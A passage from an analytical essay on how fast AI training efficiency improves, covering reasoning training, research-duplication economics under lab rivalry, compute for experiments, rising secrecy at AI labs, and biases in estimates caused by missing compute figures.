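A tenfold gain from reasoning could account for most of the acceleration. Progress of 12-fold a year compounds to about 42-fold over the roughly 18 months of data after the break. Dividing that total by 3.2, the part of the gain due to longer thinking, leaves the equivalent of 5.5-fold a year. Dividing it by the full tenfold gain leaves 2.6-fold a year, close to the estimate for the years before 2022. The second adjustment probably removes too much, since reasoning did little for some benchmarks, but it shows that one large innovation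 could look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

The compute used for reinforcement learning is also poorly known. Even for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI could only assume that the extra post-training took between 1% and 100% as much compute as training the original model. For closed models, outsiders often have no reliable figure for total training compute. If companies moved compute into a stage that outsiders undercount, measured efficiency would have risen when they did so.

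Developers may also have become better at training for benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a small advantage of 0.12 units on benchmarks that leading developers report, but it may have been due to chance. If it were real and had all appeared after April 2024, it would explain about a quarter of the extra progress in the following 18 months.

### Which causes fit the dates

The estimated break came a little over 16 months after ChatGPT's release. Rivalry between companies could still have caused the break, because companies need time to hire researchers, buy chips and train new models. But the timing isn't evidence that it did, since the expected length of the delay is unknown and almost any date would fit.

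*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another forum post, tries to match methods to the start of the faster trend, which it dates to February or March 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came too early, because OpenAI had used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Reasoning training fits better, but o1-preview did not come out until September 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend.

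This objection to reasoning models as the cause is weaker than it looks, because an estimated break in April is compatible with a real change in September. The two lines in the breakpoint analysis have to meet, so the fit cannot show a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused one, the second line would have to start climbing beforehand to reach it. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning models and other models do show a jump. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started at about 137 points, while the line for other models was at about 133. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older models' pace.

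Reasoning still can't be the whole explanation. In the same data, the best score by a model without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's training run was very large, so some of that gain came from compute. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, had scored within two points of it three weeks earlier. Better training data and ordinary post-training probably helped these models too.

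The dates can at most show which methods mattered, not why companies developed them. Pressure from rivals, for example, may have led a company to spend more on reasoning than it otherwise would have.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the acceleration should be temporary if growth in reinforcement learning was the main cause. It predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total compute. One commenter thought this slowdown had already begun. On tasks that models complete 80% of the time, instead of the usual 50%, progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, speed up with reinforcement learning, and then return to its earlier rate after o3. The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026.

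### AI systems as research assistants

AI systems that help with research could also speed up efficiency gains, but they came too late to explain a change in 2024. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, added very-high-effort code on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI was helping them get more done, though writing more code is not the same as finding better training methods.

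*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that each one-point rise in the ECI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more compute. A rough estimate based on engineers' reports puts the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and the paper reports signs that it is rising. Below 15%, AI assistance can't sustain an acceleration by itself, but it may still affect the pace of research.

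The one report of a larger effect comes from METR, which estimated in November 2026, according to Globaia, that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled on the company's own version of the ECI. METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card, mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. Public data could still show a steady 14 points a year if the doubling occurred at one company and is visible mainly in unreleased models. If the doubling is real and lasts, it should start to appear in the public scores as those models come out.

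## Whether rivalry produces more discoveries or more duplicated work

Rivalry brings more researchers, computing power and incentives. Whether these lead to more discoveries or to repeated work depends on how much the rate of discovery rises with research effort. Nobody has measured this well for language models.

Rivalry may speed discovery by leading companies to try more ideas. According to a commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a 2023 forum post, DeepMind tried about 17 configurations of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, before one worked. If each attempt had cost twice as much, the company might never have run the experiment. When a race attracts investors, companies have more money for such attempts, and those that fear losing customers have more reason to make them.

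### The research production function

The growth model that Tadepalli uses rests on a research production function, which links research effort to discovery:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of the methods), R is research effort, λ is the duplication parameter, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ R^λ / A^β, which rises with effort and falls as methods improve.

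Doubling research effort overnight would multiply the growth rate of efficiency by 1.41 if λ is 0.5 and by 1.74 if λ is 0.8. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If λ and β are both 0.5 and effort stays at its new level, growth returns to its old rate once efficiency has doubled.

Efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing too. In that steady state, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of effort. If effort doubles every year, efficiency also doubles when λ/β is 1, but rises only 1.41-fold a year when λ/β is 0.5.

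A single burst of hiring therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. If effort was already growing 2.4-fold a year, half of the boost from a sudden extra doubling disappears within about 15 months when λ is 0.5, and within 8 months when it is 0.8. The industry keeps the improvements it found in the meantime, but research effort must grow permanently faster to sustain the faster pace.

In the extreme case, where λ is zero, additional laboratories only duplicate work. Suppose five laboratories each test the same 100 ideas and find the same three that work. Together they run 500 tests but make only three discoveries, as many as one laboratory would have made alone.

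λ can fall below 1 for reasons other than duplication. A company that hires very quickly may have to take on less able researchers or spend more time coordinating them.

### What researchers know about λ and β

Most studies of software estimate only the ratio λ/β, usually by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more elaborate statistics to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for AI, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compared several areas of software. Tadepalli collected the results alongside his own:

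| Source | Area | λ/β | Range | Efficiency gain when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.8-fold |
| Tadepalli | AI, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 3.7-fold |
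| Forethought | Several areas of software | Not given | 1 to 4 | 2- to 16-fold |

These figures suggest that research effort has been productive, but they do not show how much of it was wasted on duplicated work. A λ of 1 with a β of 1 gives the same ratio as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.3, and steady growth looks identical in both cases. If effort suddenly doubled, however, the growth rate would double in the first case but rise only 1.23-fold in the second.

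Separating the two exponents is hard even with decades of data. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate them for the productivity of the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that the 67 years of data held only about as much information as three independent observations. They estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out that research effort had no effect.

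Older studies of whole economies give lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of the exponent on research effort that mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.5, and Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses from adding research effort. Many of these studies counted patents, which depend on patent law as well as on invention. The studies are a reason to take duplication seriously, but weak evidence about its size in AI. The values of 0.5 and 0.8 used above are only illustrations.

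The chess result is little evidence about rivalry in particular. Stockfish is an open project whose contributors build on the same code, so they have less reason to repeat one another's work than competing companies do.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

Staff at the leading laboratories have grown very fast in number since late 2022. Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold across AI laboratories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives two- to threefold a year for roughly the same period.

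These sources lack comparable growth rates for the years before ChatGPT. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected staff numbers for DeepMind from 2014 and OpenAI from 2016, but used them to study how companies combine researchers with computing power, not whether hiring sped up. Their figures also include product and operations staff, and companies that began selling chatbots probably needed many more of them after 2022. If so, total staff numbers exaggerate the growth in research staff.

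A larger problem is deciding whose researchers to count. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 divides efficiency growth by staff growth at the leading laboratories. If one of these laboratories hires a researcher from a university or a rival, its research effort grows but the field's does not. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli, and dividing by that rate instead would give a ratio of about 4.4.

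If only the leading laboratories matter, rivalry came with an enormous increase in effort, and efficiency grew at about the same rate as staff. If the whole sector matters, much of the apparent increase in effort may be researchers changing employers. Such moves can still help discovery if the new employer gives researchers more chips.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so spending on computing power is also a research input. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, this spending grows about 3.7-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold for staff. Assuming that efficiency grows threefold a year, the ratio λ/β is about 1.3 if staff is the only input and just under 1 if computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort.

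The share of a company's computing power that goes to experiments is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, leaving 90% for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that put OpenAI's research spending that year at a third of its training spending, or a quarter of the two combined. Differences in what counts as an experiment may explain part of this gap. Neither estimate comes with a comparable one for the years before ChatGPT.

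If the 90% figure is right, leading companies have much room both to make discoveries and to repeat experiments that their rivals keep secret.

More researchers may achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. As wages rose relative to the price of computing power, companies used much more computing power per employee. In the simplest version of the calculation, this makes the two good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. A company short of chips could then compensate with more researchers who design their experiments more carefully.

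Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. The elasticity is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. In this version, a race to build bigger models is partly self-defeating, because it also increases the compute needed for each realistic experiment. A company with four times as many chips that trains models with four times as much compute can run no more of these experiments than before.

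The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, but the second version requires measuring that number.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats AI systems as an expansion of the research workforce, but notes that limited computing power for experiments could still slow progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff numbers alone therefore understate recent growth in research effort, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

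### What one innovation costs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Gopher.

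Compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding nine innovations that needed almost no computation. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. The increase is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, but researchers may also run bigger experiments simply because they have more chips.

Even so, about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than GPT-2's training took, or with eight Nvidia H100 chips. If good ideas take so little compute to test, the race's huge increase in computing power may have mattered less than the number of people looking for them. Barnett projects that the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would leave much of the search to a few rich companies.

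Barnett counts only the experiments that appear in published papers on successful methods. His figures therefore miss failed attempts like the ones behind AlphaGo, innovations that closed laboratories don't publish, and often the larger experiments needed to confirm that a method still works in a big model. Another commenter on the 2023 post argues that most innovations would never have happened without cheap computing power, reasoning that published papers omit the trial and error behind them. Barnett's results don't refute this, since his method leaves out that trial and error.

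### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied this question in other industries. In the patent-race models developed around 1980, several firms compete to make the same discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. With more competitors, the discovery comes sooner, but together the firms tend to spend more than is best for society. This is because each firm counts the full prize as its reward, even though part of its gain is a rival's loss.

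If one firm working alone would need four years on average to make a discovery, four such firms, each with the same independent chance of success at any moment, would need one year on average for the first to succeed. But if each must first build its own computing cluster, the industry pays for four clusters to get the same discovery.

For language models, these theories predict faster progress and a lot of wasted spending. They assume that the loser gets nothing, but a company that discovers a training method after its rival can usually still use it. Repeating a rival's secret work can therefore be profitable, unlike in a strict patent race, even though it adds nothing to what the industry collectively knows.

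Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation among British firms from 1973 to 1994 rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further, forming an inverted U. They argue that evenly matched firms innovate to escape competition, since even a small lead brings higher profits. A firm that has fallen behind has less reason to catch up if fierce competition would leave it with little profit once it did.

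OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of similar ability, so by this theory competition should push them to innovate more, but it could discourage developers who are further behind. The price cuts of 2026 suggest that competition is already strong, but they do not show which side of the peak the industry is on. Leading AI companies also pay for much of their research with investors' money, so lower profits may take longer to reduce that research than in an ordinary industry.

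The inverted U is also a poor guide to how much work firms duplicate. In the theory behind it, a firm that catches up with the leader counts as innovating, so total innovation can rise without any increase in discoveries new to the industry.

### When parallel work is useful

Several attempts at the same problem are not wasteful if most attempts fail. The table below assumes that five laboratories work on one problem and succeed or fail independently. The last column gives the value of λ at which five times the effort would produce the same increase in the chance of success.

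| Chance that one laboratory succeeds | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 97% | 0.41 |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 0.07 |

When an idea will probably fail, five laboratories trying it are almost five times as likely to succeed as one, but when it is an obvious next step, the other four barely raise the chance of success. A single λ for the whole industry therefore leaves out a lot of variation, and rivalry wastes the most effort when companies all pursue the same safe improvements.

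The benefit depends on laboratories trying different things. If all five use the same flawed approach, they fail together, and the chance of success in the second row stays at 20%. Companies whose researchers read the same papers and compete on the same benchmarks may well make similar mistakes.

Repeating work can also check earlier results. Many methods that help a small model do little for a large one, so a second laboratory learns something useful when it tests a published method at a new scale. A count of research effort does not distinguish these tests from wasted work.

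The strongest evidence against heavy duplication is how much companies borrow from others. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five. The true share developed elsewhere may be higher, because developers are more likely to cite their own work. One laboratory's discovery can save many others from searching for it, at least while laboratories publish. But the list contains only methods that DeepSeek adopted, so it can't show how often other companies had already made the same discoveries privately.

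### Evidence that would separate the two effects

Duplication and the growing difficulty of finding ideas both reduce what each researcher achieves, but duplication does so as soon as more people start working on the same problems, while ideas get harder to find only as methods improve. Researchers could therefore estimate λ from a sudden surge in hiring, if they had monthly figures for research staff, experiments and efficiency from before and after it.

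The surge in effort after ChatGPT might have made it possible to estimate λ, but the available measurements are too rough. If effort doubled, progress would be only about 23% faster with a λ of 0.8 than with a λ of 0.5, and current estimates of the yearly efficiency gain differ by far more than that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes experiments in which a company randomly varies how much labour and computing power each team gets. These would be expensive, though AI agents could replace some of the researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling both would make progress 1.5 times as fast, λ is about 0.6. But managers would be guessing, and their answers would cover duplication within one company, not between rivals.

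Measuring duplication between rivals would require comparing their internal records. Suppose two laboratories of equal size each found 40 improvements in a year, and 16 of these were found independently by both. Together they found 64 different improvements, 1.6 times as many as either found alone, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. The records would need dates and sources to distinguish independent discoveries from methods one company copied from the other.

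## What secrecy does to the spread and measurement of efficiency gains

Laboratories are unlikely to show outsiders such records, since they now publish less even about the models they sell. This secrecy could slow progress by delaying the spread of good methods between companies. It could instead leave progress unchanged but distort estimates of it.

### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training compute in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also omits the hardware, the training method and how OpenAI built the training data. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition.

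Google DeepMind later introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Former researchers said DeepMind had also held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models or poor results from Google's own, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Rivals would have learned little from such work about training a model with less compute.

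The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists training data and training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about.

The averages are not strictly comparable. Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and six companies disclosed new information about compute that year, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025 the team changed many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. Among the six companies scored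 in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar trend in training code. Developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for four. In 2020, they withheld the code about as often as they released it as open source.

Some developers besides DeepSeek still publish a great deal, and Epoch AI can list fairly reliable compute figures for several other Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. But a company can release a model's parameters while withholding much other information. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 on the 2025 index. Alibaba also offers some models, including Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service.

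### Separating shared methods from company advantages

If secrecy matters, companies should differ in how well they turn compute into performance. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026, Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT tried to measure those differences. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this formula:

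logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect applies to every model released in the same nine-to-twelve-month period, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect applies to all of one company's models. The remainder is specific to a single model.

The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the logit by that amount. Dividing any other effect by β converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The period effect rose by 0.692 between the first period and the last:

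10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

Reaching a given score therefore took 7.5 times less compute in the later period than in the earlier one. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year. Varying β across its 95% interval while holding the period effect fixed gives a range of 2.3-fold to 11-fold a year.

The choice of models matters even more. The last column below comes from applying the same conversion to the fitted coefficients for each sample:

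| Sample | Models | β | Shared gain, first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Ten main developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Their larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The gain is not statistically significant for the ten main developers together, or for their smaller models. Much of the 7.5-fold gain may have come from lesser-known developers adopting methods that the leaders already had, which would mean that methods were spreading quite well. The 51-fold figure for larger models doesn't fit that explanation, although splitting the sample by compute leaves little variation for estimating β.

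Oddly, the whole shared gain appears between the first period and the middle one, which ended in June 2024, and none appears afterwards. Slower spread of new methods could produce this pattern, but so could noise, since the standard errors are large enough to allow a modest further gain. The study also excludes reasoning models, because the data don't include how much compute those models use to answer questions.

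### What the developer effect captures

The most efficient developers appear to need about 61 times less compute than small ones. If secret methods explained this, the most secretive companies should have the clearest advantages, but they don't:

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
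| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The intervals, calculated from the published standard errors with β held fixed, are too wide to show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are more efficient than small developers. The two companies with clear and very large advantages, Nvidia and Microsoft, are represented mostly by small models that anyone can download.

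Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good datasets and teacher models. This matters for models like Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which the study lists at 10^21.4 FLOP of training compute, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling the original into what was left, so the figure omits most of the compute behind it. Microsoft's Phi models benefit in a similar way from synthetic text. Neither approach is secret, since both companies have described what they did.

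Training a model to do well on a particular benchmark would also look like an efficiency gain. When the researchers replaced MMLU-Pro with a mathematics test, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between models within the same company grew much more. After adjusting for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficiently on the mathematics test. The researchers suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. Outsiders can't easily check, because no company on the 2025 transparency index adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests.

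The 41-fold spread among a single company's models is a reason for caution about the 61-fold difference between companies. Secrecy can't explain large differences among a company's own models, so they must have another cause, possibly specialisation. The data also contain many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with almost identical compute figures, so any difference in their scores counts as a difference in efficiency.

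### How much the frontier result depends on guesses

The study's other main finding is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This rests mainly on comparing Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher on the logit scale. The study attributes 2.9 to more compute, 0.7 to shared methods, 0.3 to company advantages and −1.3 to a model-specific effect.

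OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The study's figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models. That estimate is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, which came out later. If the true number were a tenth as large, compute would still account for most of the improvement, 2.1 of the 2.5. The negative effect, which makes GPT-4.5 look inefficient by OpenAI's standards, would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5.

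Because of this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from that website. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model in the last period, and compute still appears to dominate. But they list V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times the correct figure of 3.3 × 10^24, apparently because they counted all its parameters instead of only the active ones.

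This error changes how much of the improvement can be attributed to scaling. From Llama 2 70B to V3, the score rose by 1.84 on the logit scale. With the published compute figure, scaling contributes 1.5 of that, or about 80%. With the lower figure, it contributes 0.5, or about 27%, and the rest has to come from better methods, data and teacher models. The 27% is rough because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also shift β, but the check still supports the frontier result much less than it seemed to.

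### How quickly other developers catch up

How long a closed company's lead lasts is a more direct measure of whether secrecy works. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best model with openly available parameters and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model must have a higher central score rather than a statistically similar one.

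An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The lag has increased since then, but the later window covers only five months, so this is weak evidence that methods now spread more slowly. Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. On tests of cyber capability, open models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

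Reasoning training is the clearest case of a method spreading despite secrecy. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, yet DeepSeek released R1 with open parameters and a detailed report just over four months after o1-preview. OpenAI could keep its recipe secret, but selling the model revealed that the approach worked.

Open developers usually have less compute, so their models can lag in capability even if their methods do not. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 148 ECI points. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, has 150 points and a speculative compute estimate 11 times as high. By the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used, having a tenth of the compute should by itself put a developer about seven to eight months behind. The observed lag is shorter, so the best open developers seem to use training compute at least as efficiently as their closed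 rivals. Distillation and training for benchmarks could explain part of this, and neither requires knowing the rival's methods.

Employees also carry knowledge between companies. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the research firm Zeki, as reported by Fortune. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, secrecy partly undermines its own purpose by encouraging people who know the methods to leave. How much they pass on is unknown, and nobody seems to have published a count of methods that rival labs discovered independently.

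### When a delay slows progress

If methods improve threefold a year and a follower learns of each improvement six months late, the follower always needs 1.7 times as much compute as the leader for the same result. With a four-month delay, it needs 1.4 times as much. This is a real disadvantage, but the follower's methods still improve threefold a year, because a constant delay keeps the follower behind without slowing its rate of improvement.

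The follower's rate of improvement falls only while the delay is growing. If the delay rises from nothing to six months over two years, the follower's methods improve 5.2-fold in that time (2.3-fold a year) instead of ninefold (threefold a year). Once the delay stops growing, the rate returns to threefold a year. A turn to secrecy could therefore cause a temporary slowdown after 2023, even if the leading companies kept discovering things as fast as before.

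Secrecy could do lasting harm if researchers need one another's results to make the next discovery. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* argues that private research slows the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow. The history of the transformer supports this argument, since Google published the design and other companies developed most of the leading language models that use it. But secrecy slows closed laboratories less than open ones. A closed laboratory can read everything that DeepSeek publishes and add its own secret methods, so it misses only what other closed laboratories withhold.

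The available figures fit a modest slowdown better than a severe one. The shared gain of about 3.5-fold a year comes mostly from models released after OpenAI stopped publishing, and it is no lower than the threefold estimate for the years before. Nobody can observe how fast methods would have spread if companies had stayed open.

### Missing models in catch-up estimates

A model with no compute figure drops out of a catch-up estimate. Whether this makes progress look faster or slower depends on when the missing models came out. In the invented example below, the least compute needed for some capability really falls fourfold a year, from 10^25 FLOP:

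| Models with known compute | First known model | Last known model | Measured yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10^25 at the start | 6.3 × 10^23 after two years | 4-fold |
| All except the efficient early ones | 2.0 × 10^25 after six months | 6.3 × 10^23 after two years | 10-fold |
| All except the efficient later ones | 1.0 × 10^25 at the start | 1.9 × 10^24 after two years | 2.3-fold |
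| Only open models, which always need three times as much | 3.0 × 10^25 at the start | 1.9 × 10^24 after two years | 4-fold |

Scher's data probably contain errors in both directions. Because he had no compute figure for o1, his steepest line starts with Grok 3, which makes progress look too fast. His lines for lower scores start with GPT-4, which has a reasonable compute estimate, but they lack many of the later small closed models, which probably makes progress look too slow.

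OpenAI released one such model, GPT-5 nano, in August 2025, two days after the open model gpt-oss-120b, and the two have almost the same ECI score. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If GPT-5 nano took less, a catch-up line that omits it falls too slowly. The exception is if OpenAI distilled GPT-5 nano from a larger model, because its own training compute would then be misleadingly low.

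### Missing models in frontier estimates

Leaving out closed models can raise estimates of frontier progress, because the best remaining models are open ones, which are less capable but also use much less compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both of Epoch AI's capability scales, which makes it possible to convert ECI points into the units that Ho, Denain and colleagues used. Their formula then gives an efficiency gain of about 8-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replacing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5 raises the estimate to about 12-fold a year.

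The second figure partly measures catch-up, because Moonshot was following companies that had already reached this level. So as closed models disappear from the data, an estimate of progress at the frontier can rise even if that progress has not changed.

Guessing how much compute closed models used introduces a different error. The error cancels when outsiders calculate a rate if they overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, but if they overestimate it only for the newest models, progress looks slower than it was. A tenfold overestimate at the end of a two-year record reduces the measured yearly gain by a factor of 3.2.

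Estimating the return to compute is also becoming harder. The sixfold estimate relied on Meta's Llama families, which were openly documented. But Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is available only as a hosted service, and Epoch AI has no compute figure for it.

The most troublesome compute estimates are those inferred from performance. Stanford HAI notes that when Epoch AI can't estimate a model's compute from its hardware or design, it may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and older methods would have needed 10^25 for the same score. An estimate based on the score would be 10^25, which leaves out the company's fivefold gain. A study that includes such estimates will understate progress, most of all for the companies with the best secret methods.
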